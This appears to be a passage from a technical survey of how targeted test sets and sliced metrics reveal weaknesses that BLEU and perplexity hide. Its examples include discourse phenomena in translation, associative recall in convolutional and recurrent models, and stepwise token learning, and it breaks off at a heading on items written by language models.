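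Choosing a training setting raises the same difficulty. The two-pass system learned partly from its own drafts and partly from correct translations with 20% of the tokens replaced at random. The researchers varied the share of these corrupted translations from zero to 75%. BLEU stayed between 32.31 and 32.45, while accuracy on cohesion rose from 48.7% to 65.0% and accuracy on deixis fell from 84.1% to 80.0%. BLEU doesn't help with this choice, and a single targeted set would hide the trade-off, so the developer needs both sets and has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

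*Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) was a follow-up that used the same test sets and added human judgements. The researchers translated Russian passages into English and back, one sentence at a time, which introduced the inconsistencies typical of translating sentences separately. They then trained a model to restore the original passages. When applied to the output of a system without context, this repair model raised the deixis score from 50.0% to 91.8% and the cohesion score from 45.9% to 80.6%, while BLEU rose from 33.91 to 34.60. On verb ellipsis it scored 75.2%, below the two-pass system's 80.0%, although its BLEU was higher. Russian seldom omits the verb in these constructions, so English translated from Russian rarely contains a bare "did" for the model to learn from.

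The judges compared 700 ordinary passages before and after repair. They rated the two versions equal in 52% of cases, preferred the repaired version in 35%, and preferred the original in 13%. This is the best evidence in these early studies that the targeted gains matter to readers. However, the sample excluded passages that the model had left unchanged. Some of the preference may also be for better individual sentences rather than consistency, because a version of the model that repaired each sentence separately had already gained 0.2 BLEU.

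### The same systems on subtitles and news

Huo and colleagues tested a wide range of context-aware designs on several kinds of text. For pronouns, they compared a Transformer without context with two that also received the previous English sentence. One of those two translated both sentences. They measured accuracy on ContraPro and computed APT, which scores how often the pronouns in a system's own translations match those in the reference. They applied APT to subtitles, the WMT 2018 news test, and about 1,100 news sentences in which a program had found a link to the previous sentence.

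| System | BLEU, subtitles | ContraPro accuracy | APT, ContraPro | APT, news | APT, selected news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 37.3 | 48.7% | 35.4% | 40.6% | 24.0% |
| Previous sentence, English only | 37.5 | 64.3% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 25.6% |
| Previous sentence, both languages | 38.2 | 82.6% | 49.5% | 41.1% | 26.1% |

Accuracy on ContraPro rose by 33.9 points, while BLEU on ordinary subtitles rose by 0.9. On news, even the pronoun score rose by only half a point. The researchers attribute this to the news test having few pronouns that depend on another sentence. The larger gain on the selected sentences, 2.1 points, supports their explanation. But the gain on ContraPro was 14.1 points by the same measure, so rarity cannot fully explain the small gains on news. The news systems had 338,000 sentence pairs with context to learn from, compared with 22.5 million for the subtitle systems,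 which may well have contributed.

The two context-aware systems also differ much less in the translations they produce than in how they rank translations given to them. On the same sentences, they differ by 18.3 points in ContraPro accuracy but by 2.1 in APT, and both score 33.1 in BLEU. The contrastive test supplies the correct German for the previous sentence, which a system doesn't have when it translates a whole text by itself.

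Huo and colleagues found another rare capability by accident. Headlines make up 3.9% of the news test and are the only items with no preceding sentence, so a context-aware system can recognise them. Their best news system improved headlines by 4.5 BLEU, from 19.9 to 24.4, mainly because it no longer expanded them into full sentences. It improved both the rest of the text and the test as a whole by 1.7 BLEU, so the larger gain was visible only when headlines were scored separately.

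They also showed that adding context can raise a system's BLEU score even when the system doesn't use the information in it. In a test on product descriptions, they condensed the product's title into a single vector and gave it to the system as context, which raised BLEU from 33.7 to 34.5. Using a vector of random numbers instead raised it to 34.7. The original translations had been too short, and any extra input made them longer, which reduced BLEU's brevity penalty. So neither a higher BLEU score nor an unchanged one shows whether a system is using context better.

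### Large language models on discourse tests

Language models do much better than the systems of 2018. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) reports that EuroLLM 1.7B, a small open model, scored 83.1% on ContraPro with one sentence of context. The best recurrent system had scored 60% with the same amount of context.

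The same study repeated the old experiment by changing only one attention head, a component that determines which other words a model draws on when it processes a given word. The researchers adjusted the head so that it attended more strongly from a German pronoun to its antecedent. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points, far more than chance would produce on 12,000 items. On 10,000 ordinary subtitle examples, BLEU fell slightly, from 21.41 to 21.33, as did COMET, the learned metric, from 0.7862 to 0.7857.

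Larger models get nearly perfect scores on short, hand-written items. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on an English–French set from 2018, with 200 items for pronouns and 200 for consistent word choice. For each item, the model picked the better of two translations. The system released with the set scored 72% on pronouns and 57% on word choice. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 97% and 96% when asked to reason step by step. The smaller Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) scored 50% on pronouns with the same prompt, no better than guessing.

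Those top scores come from half of each set, 100 items. On the half that the researchers had used to develop their prompts, GPT-4o got 88% on pronouns. The items also come in groups of four that share most of their wording, so the 97% is less precise than a score on 100 independent items would be. Still, frontier models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and the test is probably now too easy to separate the best of them. When the models wrote their own translations of the pronoun sentences, COMET did not separate even the older models. GPT-4 scored 0.92 and GPT-4o 0.91 with reasoning, although GPT-4 had picked the right translation only 88% of the time on the half where GPT-4o got 97%.

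Longer documents are harder for open models. Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025), in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, used 60 English documents with Portuguese translations, which other researchers had selected because they contained many such problems. They scored pronouns by F1, which combines the share of the reference translation's context-dependent pronouns that a system reproduces with the share of the system's own context-dependent pronouns that appear in the reference. F1 penalises some acceptable alternatives, so a perfect translator might not score 100. The best of four open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters scored 60, and an older translation system that received no context scored 47.

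TowerInstruct, a model trained for translation, scored 60 when the researchers had it produce 50 candidate translations and kept the one most similar to the rest. It scored 50 with the usual method of taking the most likely word at each step. The model could often produce a better translation than the usual method picked, so part of the shortfall came from that method.

Their results also include new cases where pronoun scores rose while corpus-level metrics fell. Giving TowerInstruct five earlier sentences with their translations raised its pronoun score from 39 to 60 but lowered its score on a reference-free variant of COMET from 83.0 to 82.0. For Qwen3, a general-purpose model, the same context raised the pronoun score from 40 to 52 but lowered BLEU from 54.1 to 52.4. The researchers suspect that the COMET variant gives shorter output higher scores, since translations made without context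 were shorter on average.

*Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with language models, describes experiments in which replacing the real context with random text barely affected models' scores on automatic metrics. It concludes that the models were not using context properly. That may be true, but because these scores are so insensitive to pronouns, they would probably have stayed much the same even if the models had been using context. A 2025 comparison by Mohammed and Niculae is more informative because it measured pronouns separately. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), they altered the context given to nine language models and found that gains in document-level quality did not carry over to pronouns. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used a reader's task, counting how many people a translated passage mentions,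 which depends on its pronouns. Translations with high quality scores did not reliably lead to correct counts.

A good result on one phenomenon also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *You Are What You Train* (2025), Maka, Semerci and colleagues varied how many training examples required context. For an English-to-German system, BLEU changed by less than 2% while accuracy on the phenomenon they had added examples of rose by up to 30%. In a similar experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, extra English-to-German examples of grammatical gender raised accuracy by 7.6 points on gender, but by only 0.6 on formality and 1.0 on omitted verbs. A high ContraPro score is therefore evidence about how a model handles pronouns, but weak evidence about whether it will keep to one form of "you".

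Newer metrics have not removed the need for such tests. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) added errors to machine translations into French, Spanish and German. The errors were noticeable mainly when sentences were read together, such as a repeated word replaced with a synonym. They then checked whether eight metrics, some based on language models, scored the unaltered translations higher. None reliably captured coherence across a document. The metrics did best on passages of about three sentences, because longer ones diluted the errors. The evidence for pronouns is weaker than for word choice, because it comes from only 24 source documents rather than 184.

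## Rare tokens in language-model perplexity

Dilution can be calculated exactly for perplexity, whereas for BLEU it can only be estimated. The logarithm of perplexity is the mean loss per token, where a token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The identity for mean accuracy therefore also applies to log perplexity, with losses in place of accuracies. If a slice (a subset of the text scored separately) contains a share f of the tokens and its mean loss changes by d, the log perplexity changes by f × d, so the perplexity is multiplied by e^(f × d). For example, if a model's perplexity doubles on 1% of the tokens and stays the same elsewhere, its overall perplexity rises by 0.7%.

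A wrong answer lowers an accuracy score by at most one item, but a token's loss has no upper limit. If a model assigns the right token a probability of one in a million, its loss on that token is 13.8, several times a typical average. Confident errors on rare tokens can therefore raise perplexity noticeably, while uncertainty about them has little effect.

### Recalling an earlier pair of words

Transformers use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Gated convolutions are an alternative that needs less computation for long texts. A convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend only on how far back each token is, and a gate multiplies the result by another transformation of the input. By 2023, some gated-convolution models had come close to Transformers in perplexity.

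In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues investigated which tokens accounted for the remaining gap. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Much of the gap came from associative recall, the ability to use an association that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice and the model reads "Tim" again, it should predict "Rice".

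Nobody had labelled the tokens that require recall, so the researchers used a simple rule to identify them. They counted a token if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already appeared in the same text, and if that pair occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize during training. The rule selected 6.4% of the tokens.

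| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| Convolution without gates | 128 million | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 |
| Attention | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

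The smaller Hyena model's perplexity is 5% higher than the smaller attention model's overall, but 2.3 times as high on the recall tokens. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability, so on those tokens the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of 46%, and Hyena 20%. Judged by overall perplexity alone, the gap looks like a slight difference in general quality.

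The two models' losses on these tokens were 0.77 and 1.61. The difference of 0.84, multiplied by 0.064, is about 0.05. Their overall losses were 2.40 and 2.45, so the recall tokens account for the whole gap. On the other tokens Hyena was slightly better, with a loss of 2.51 against 2.52.

Recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap across the gated-convolution models, ranging from 66% for one medium-sized model to 100% for several others. For the convolution without gates, they accounted for only 40%, because that model was worse at everything. Scoring recall tokens separately therefore distinguished a specific weakness from a general one. The specific weakness was also large. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model twenty times its size.

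The researchers scored more than ten million tokens, so sampling noise was not the main obstacle. Their rule is approximate, though, because it misses cases such as recall of a paraphrase and includes some repetitions that a model could have predicted anyway. To test their diagnosis, they added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. The model's perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a full attention model. When they added attention at random positions instead, the perplexity was 6.17. This is good evidence that the original model lacked a way to look up earlier tokens.

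However, the same change also lowered perplexity on the other tokens, from 11.52 to 10.50. By the dilution identity, these tokens contributed about 0.09 to the overall reduction in loss, and the recall tokens contributed 0.06. Attention may have helped with kinds of recall that the rule does not count, such as recall of names that are common in the training data. If so, more than 6.4% of tokens depend on recall.

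### A recall test that the weaker models had passed

These results were surprising because gated convolutions had already passed a targeted test of recall. In that test, the model reads a list of keys and values, such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", followed by one key, such as "B", and must give its value, 3. Each input has only one query, always in the same position, and the vocabulary is small, often fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions solved this task perfectly at most input lengths.

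In real text, a model may have to recall several associations in one passage, at different positions, and from a much larger vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. A typical input is "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" followed by the keys A, C, F, E and B, for which the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers trained small two-layer models on inputs of 64 to 512 tokens and varied their width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the number of tokens in the input. Their filters are fixed once training ends, so a filter that retrieves information from ten tokens back is useful only when the matching key is ten tokens back. An input with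 several queries can have many different distances between queries and their matching keys. Attention finds keys by their content, so distance matters much less.

The older test missed the weakness because its items were easier than the cases in real text. Dilution was not the cause, since every item required recall. The slice of real text revealed the weakness, and the new test then made it easy to study.

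Part of the gap on MQAR depended on training settings. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that some models learn the task only within a narrow range of learning rates. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and the four rates in the original study could miss that range. With better settings, Mamba, a model that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, solved the task on inputs much longer than its width. Hyena still lagged behind attention at small widths. A failure on a synthetic test may therefore reflect poor training rather than a limit of the design.

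Mamba also had difficulty with recall outside synthetic tests. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) compared a Transformer and a Mamba model, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. On six tasks that required information from the prompt, the Transformer averaged 47.8 and Mamba 34.7. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and six times as much training data matched the Transformer's perplexity but scored only 42.8. Showing that model the prompt twice raised its score to 52.6, so it was able to use some of the information it had missed on a single reading. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) still uses MQAR to study how large Mamba's memory must be as the vocabulary grows.

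### Words that depend on distant text

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier targeted set that also tested whether language models could use what they had read. The set contains 10,022 passages from novels in which the last word is easy to guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one passage, a character asks not to have chains put on her, and the final sentence ends "but he put down the ___". To screen each passage, the researchers first required two people in a row to guess the word from the full text. They then showed only the last sentence to up to ten people, who had three guesses each, and discarded the passage if anyone succeeded. About one in 25 candidates passed both steps, and each finished item cost $1.24.

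The best ordinary language model in the study, a recurrent network, guessed the last word of 21.9% of unfiltered passages from the same novels, but of none in LAMBADA. Choosing a random capitalised word from the LAMBADA passage would have scored 7.3%, because many of the answers are names. The contrast exaggerates the model's weakness, because before testing any passages on people, the researchers removed every one whose last word was reasonably predictable to any of four simpler language models. They acknowledged that this made standard models fail "by design".

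As models began to accept longer inputs, developers cited low perplexity on long documents as evidence that the models could use them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that perplexity may mainly reflect prediction from nearby text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this on a task where the model must find a number in a long document. Most tokens in the expected answer belong to a set phrase copied from the question. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the set phrase hardly did.

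Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a second language model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token, they compared the probability that this model gave it after the full text with the probability after only the last 4,096 tokens:

long–short difference = log p(token | full text) − log p(token | last 4,096 tokens)

A token counted as a key token if the distant text made it more than 7.4 times as likely (a log-probability difference above 2) and its probability after the full text was above about 14% (a log probability above −2). The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. In a corpus of government reports, fewer than 10% of the tokens met the first condition.

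Their metric, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on the key tokens. The table shows how LongPPL and ordinary perplexity on the government reports correlated with models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a good metric should have a correlation close to −1.

| Metric | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
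| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

LongPPL no longer distinguished good models from bad ones when each model under test selected its own key tokens. The researchers therefore needed a separate model that was good at using long texts to select the tokens, though an 8-billion-parameter model was enough. Selecting tokens by repeated word sequences also worked less well, which suggests that a rule like the one in *Zoology* is a rough guide to long-context ability.

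Distant text also helps with other tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the available context improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. The two findings are compatible because many tokens can improve slightly while only a few improve greatly.

Another fault of perplexity remains even if the evaluator chooses the right tokens. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, point out that it measures confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right on a share a of them, and always gives its chosen answer a probability c. Its log perplexity is

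−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

When choosing between two tokens, a model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has an average log loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a higher loss, 0.69 nats, because each of its few errors adds so much. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy as well as perplexity for a slice whose tokens have clear right answers.

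Veličković and colleagues also proved an extreme case of dilution for Transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some infinitely long string with complete certainty, it must copy other strings wrongly even though its log perplexity on them approaches zero. In experiments, they compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's predictions for the two became almost identical, so it missed the final 1. That error has a weight of only 1/N in the log perplexity of a string of N tokens.

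### Sudden gains under a smooth average

As developers train language models on more text, the average loss usually falls smoothly. Individual skills need not improve in the same way. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and learns the most frequently used ones first. They assumed that the k-th most common skill is needed for a share pₖ of the tokens, with pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive α. If learning a skill reduces the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it, then the mean loss after n skills is

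Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that require a skill the model hasn't yet learned. It shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−α, so the mean loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly. Skills learned later are rarer, so learning them lowers the mean loss by less.

To test this, the researchers built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, the 100th about one in 1,800, and the 500th about one in 17,000. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the mean loss declined smoothly.

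Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined ten million tokens in the Pythia models, a series of Transformers of different sizes. Loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Most tokens may need several skills, or the learning may be gradual. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything is learned in discrete steps.

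A much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tracked individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off again. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, so how fast the mean loss fell depended mainly on how many tokens the model was learning at that point. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to each token's loss, a method that will find one main drop even where there were several. Still, the average of the fitted curves closely matched the real loss.

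Even the loss on a single token can depend on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same time. The groups corresponded to digit positions. When the researchers also split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's weights had moved, they found another skill, carrying a digit to the next column.

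### When overall loss predicts a skill

If models learn skills in a fixed order, their overall loss indicates how many skills they have learned, and therefore which ones. The token study gives some support for a fixed order. Wang and colleagues repeated a training run with different random seeds, and the loss on the example tokens they show dropped at nearly the same times in all three runs. So overall loss should be most informative for models of the same design trained on similar data.

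The results for recall are consistent with this. Within each design in the first table, the larger model has lower perplexity both overall and on the recall tokens. Across designs, lower overall perplexity does not always come with lower perplexity on the recall tokens. The 358-million-parameter Hyena model has lower overall perplexity than the 125-million-parameter attention model (10.07 against 11.01), but higher perplexity on the recall tokens (3.83 against 2.16). Someone who chose between them by overall perplexity would pick the model that is much worse at recall.

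The amount of training matters too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard Transformer with six hybrids, in which every second layer used a substitute for full attention that needs less compute. The researchers trained small models and fitted curves to predict the results at different amounts of training. The curves for overall loss almost coincided throughout. On LongPPL, the designs differed widely early in training and then converged. The slowest to improve was a hybrid whose substitute layers attended to the last 2,048 tokens. This nearby text was usually enough to predict the next token, so training did less to teach the full-attention layers to search further back. Equal loss was therefore a poor guide to long-context ability early in training and a better one later.

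Overall loss can also be the better measure when the skill does not depend on a small set of tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares several ways of writing out the steps of a solution. For one model, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well each way worked, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. LongPPL emphasizes tokens whose prediction depends on distant text, and these solutions were too short to contain much of it.

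Michaud and colleagues suggested that developers might forecast when a model will learn a skill from the skill's frequency. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, a skill ten times rarer requires ten times as much training text. This is a useful first estimate, but other factors also affect the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under a basic training method, stochastic gradient descent, and proposes a "domino" model as an alternative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A skill that builds on others may therefore appear later than its frequency suggests.

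## Where the test items come from

How researchers obtain test items affects how many they can collect, how closely the items resemble real text, and which failures the set can expose. A program extracted ContraPro's pronouns from subtitles, while LAMBADA relied on people who read each passage and guessed its last word. Among the sets that Belinkov and Glass surveyed, those written by hand typically had a few hundred items, and those built automatically had from several thousand to more than a million. The handwritten sets covered more varied phenomena in finer detail.

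### Sentences written by experts

Isabelle and colleagues wrote 108 English sentences to test translation into French. They began with divergences, places where the closest French translation needs a different structure from the English. For example, "Terry swam across the river" becomes *Terry a traversé la rivière à la nage*, literally "Terry crossed the river by swimming". They sorted the divergences into 26 types and wrote short sentences for each, usually at least three. With two exceptions, they used only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training corpus, so that unfamiliar vocabulary would not cause failures.

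Each sentence has a reference translation and a yes-or-no question. For example, when "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us" is translated into French, the verb must be plural to agree with "calls", and the question is whether the verb agrees with its subject. A translation with other mistakes can therefore pass. Three bilingual speakers of French gave 1,296 answers in all for four systems' translations, and all three agreed on 89% of the translations.

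| System | BLEU, WMT 2014 news | All sentences | Word forms | Verb and phrase patterns | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 34.2 | 31% | 16% | 42% | 33% |
| Statistical, with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% | 16% | 46% | 33% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% | 72% | 52% | 40% |
| Google's neural system | not measured | 68% | 65% | 62% | 75% |

The extra French text raised the statistical system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its success rate by only one point. The neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU above that, but its success rate was 21 points higher. This gap probably overstates its general advantage, because the researchers chose some of the sentences knowing what statistical systems did badly. Even so, the neural system mistranslated all six common idioms in the set, while the statistical system trained on the same data got three right.

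Scores for a single type are very imprecise. If a system passes all three sentences of a type, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 100%. These scores are therefore better used as hints about where to look than as measurements.

An expert also has to write a new test for each direction of translation. Translating "know" into French requires a choice between *savoir* and *connaître*, but both verbs become "know" in English. Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, therefore wrote 506 new sentences for translation into English. They took many examples from a published grammar that contrasts the two languages, and others from their own experience with translation systems. They scored two systems on two dates themselves, making 2,024 judgments. They did not need to recruit raters, but the results depended on the opinions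 of the people who wrote the test.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has built much larger handwritten sets. Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues (2022), in *A Linguistically Motivated Test Suite to Semi-Automatically Evaluate German–English Machine Translation Output*, describe about 5,000 sentences in each direction, covering more than 100 phenomena. They made each item in the following steps:

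1. An expert writes a sentence likely to cause one particular error, and at least one other expert checks it. One example is *Er las gerne Novellen* ("He liked to read novellas"), because *Novellen* looks like "novels".
2. Several translation systems translate the sentence.
3. The expert writes text patterns that recognise right and wrong answers, here "novellas" and "novels".
4. More systems translate the sentence, and a program applies the patterns to their output.
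5. If neither pattern matches, a person decides. One system wrote "short stories", which the expert accepted and added to the patterns.

The patterns therefore cover more translations each year. In 2018, people had to check between 10% and 45% of a system's German-to-English translations, but by 2021 the share had fallen to around 6%. The English-to-German set had almost no patterns when it entered the WMT evaluation in 2021, so people had to check about 85% of those translations. Checking took 45 to 80 hours in each annual round, in addition to the time spent writing the items.

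The number of items for a phenomenon in the DFKI suite does not reflect how common the phenomenon is. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (2019) reports between 20 and 180 sentences for each of 107 phenomena. An average over the suite therefore depends on what the experts chose to write, and it can hide a weakness just as a corpus-level metric can. In 2021, English-to-German systems passed 94.8% of the items on average but only 14.6% of the idioms. The sentences are short so that the cause of an error is clear, but this means they do not test how a system handles the same construction in a long sentence.

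Macketanz and colleagues published only half of the items for each phenomenon. They kept the rest private in case developers train systems on the public half.

Experts still write such sets. Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues tested the ten best English-to-Russian systems from WMT 2025 on 465 handmade items (*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, 2025). The items resemble exercises from university translation courses and cover 55 phenomena, with about eight items for each. Rehlinger built a suite for Luxembourgish because existing automatic evaluation gave little reliable information about which errors systems made (*A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT*, 2026).

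### Sentences mined from existing text

If a program can recognise a phenomenon, it can collect far more examples than an expert could write. This method suits long-distance dependencies, in which words that belong together are separated by other words. In the German sentence *ich trat ihm in wahnsinniger Wut entgegen*, the verb *trat* would mean "stepped" by itself, but with *entgegen* at the end of the sentence it means something like "confronted". A system has to connect the two words to translate either correctly.

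Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, searched for such sentences in 51,467 translated sentence pairs from books and 3,000 from WMT's 2013 news test. They used a dependency parser, a program that marks the grammatical relations between words. They kept a sentence if the parser linked a verb to a particle such as *entgegen* and at least one word stood between them. They wrote similar rules for reflexive verbs and for English prepositions separated from their objects, as in "the boy I read the book to". To find large differences in word order, they used a program that matches words with their translations and kept sentences in which a matched pair was at least five positions apart.

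| Phenomenon | Sentences from books | Sentences from news |
|---|---|---|
| German verb and separated particle | 7,584 | 232 |
| German reflexive verb | 8,122 | 281 |
| English verb and separated particle | 786 | 17 |
| English reflexive verb | 1,188 | 11 |
| English preposition without its object beside it | 191 | 8 |
| Large difference in word order | 7,457 | 306 |

Mining also gives an estimate of the frequency f, which an expert's set cannot provide. The English prepositions occur in 8 of 3,000 news sentences, or 0.27%, so collecting 200 examples would take about 75,000 sentences of similar text. Collecting 200 examples of German particles would take fewer than 2,600.

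Most of the work is in writing the rules and checking a sample of the results. Choshen and Abend examined about 260 of the extracted sentences by hand and found that between 85% and 87% contained the phenomenon. Sentences that lack it shrink the measured difference between systems. If they make up 15% of the set and two systems do equally well on them, a difference of d on the phenomenon appears as 0.85 × d over the whole set.

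A check of this kind cannot show how many suitable sentences the parser missed. These omissions may matter more, because long-distance relations are difficult for parsers too, and the missed sentences could include many of the hardest ones. The rules also accept some easy cases. For example, the German verb *befinden* always appears with the reflexive pronoun *sich*, so a translation system can ignore the pronoun and still translate the verb correctly.

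Choshen and Abend's sets were large enough to score with BLEU, but BLEU was a weak measure of the phenomenon. On the German particle verbs from books, a Transformer's score fell only from 7.52 to 7.49 when the minimum gap between verb and particle rose from one word to three. Two annotators also judged a sample of German-to-English translations, looking only at the separated words. The mined sentences did become harder with distance, as the annotators found 60% correct at a distance of one, 54% at two and 38% at five.

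A program can search the input for difficult constructions, and it can also search a system's output for errors. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models*, recommend searching the output for errors so rare that a fixed set of test cases would seldom trigger them. Their team wrote detectors for seven kinds of translation error and ran them over large amounts of text. One detector, which checks whether a translation keeps the original's units and currencies, found that Google's system had translated "6 feet" as *6 Meter* and £14 as 15 €.

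The detectors need no reference translations, so an evaluator can apply them to any amount of text. Raunak and colleagues designed them to raise very few false alarms, accepting that the detectors would miss some errors. The number of flagged translations is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true number of errors. The approach is useful for rare behaviours, where an evaluator may know what a bad output looks like without knowing which inputs cause it.

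### Altered items and filled templates

An evaluator who already has a test set can make new items by editing existing ones, provided they know how each edit affects the right answer. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020, in which each new item differs slightly from an existing one but has a different right answer. For instance, someone might change "I would gladly watch it again" in a positive film review to "I would never watch it again". A model that relies on the rest of the review will still classify it as positive.

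CheckList, also introduced in 2020, by Ribeiro and colleagues, organises tests by capability. Some tests check whether a model can do one simple thing. Others edit an input and check whether the output correctly changes or stays the same. For example, if a program classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding a negation should reverse its classification, but replacing one person's name with another should not affect it.

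Test writers often produce such items from templates, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills from word lists. A template such as "I didn't [verb] the [noun]" can generate thousands of items in seconds. Belinkov and Glass note that templates give the writer precise control over vocabulary but make the language less natural. Sentences from one template are also far from independent.

The same principle applies to contrastive pairs in translation. Belinkov and Glass describe a set of almost 100,000 pairs that Sennrich made by applying simple rules to reference translations, such as changing a word's gender or number to create an agreement error.

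Open-ended writing tasks are harder, because a changed output may be equally good. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, made 80 test sets for GEM, a benchmark of tasks such as summarising news and describing the contents of a table. The sets are of three kinds:

- 31 are slices of existing test data, such as inputs of a certain length or tables about people from a certain continent.
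- 24 contain altered inputs. The researchers introduced typing errors, removed final punctuation, replaced numbers, shuffled the order of the facts to be described, or translated the text into German and back.
- 25 contain other data, including samples of the training data and news articles about Covid-19, which began after the original datasets were collected.

For the altered sets, they usually took about 500 items and compared a model's outputs on the original and altered versions. Using the same items matters because a random 500 might be easier or harder than the full test. Scores fell after every kind of alteration, although none was meant to change what counted as a good output. On the Covid-19 articles, scores were almost 40% lower than on the ordinary test sets.

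Programs that alter text can damage it. Mille and colleagues discarded back-translated sentences whose length had changed by more than 35%, which removed 22% of the dialogue items. This filter can miss sentences that lost their meaning but stayed about the same length, so some of the drop after back-translation may come from faulty items.

Slices and alterations also inherit the gaps of the original test. The researchers found that in a Czech dataset of restaurant descriptions, every restaurant name in the test data appeared in the training data. No slice of the test data could show how a model handles a new name, so they would have had to collect or write new items.

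### Items written by language models

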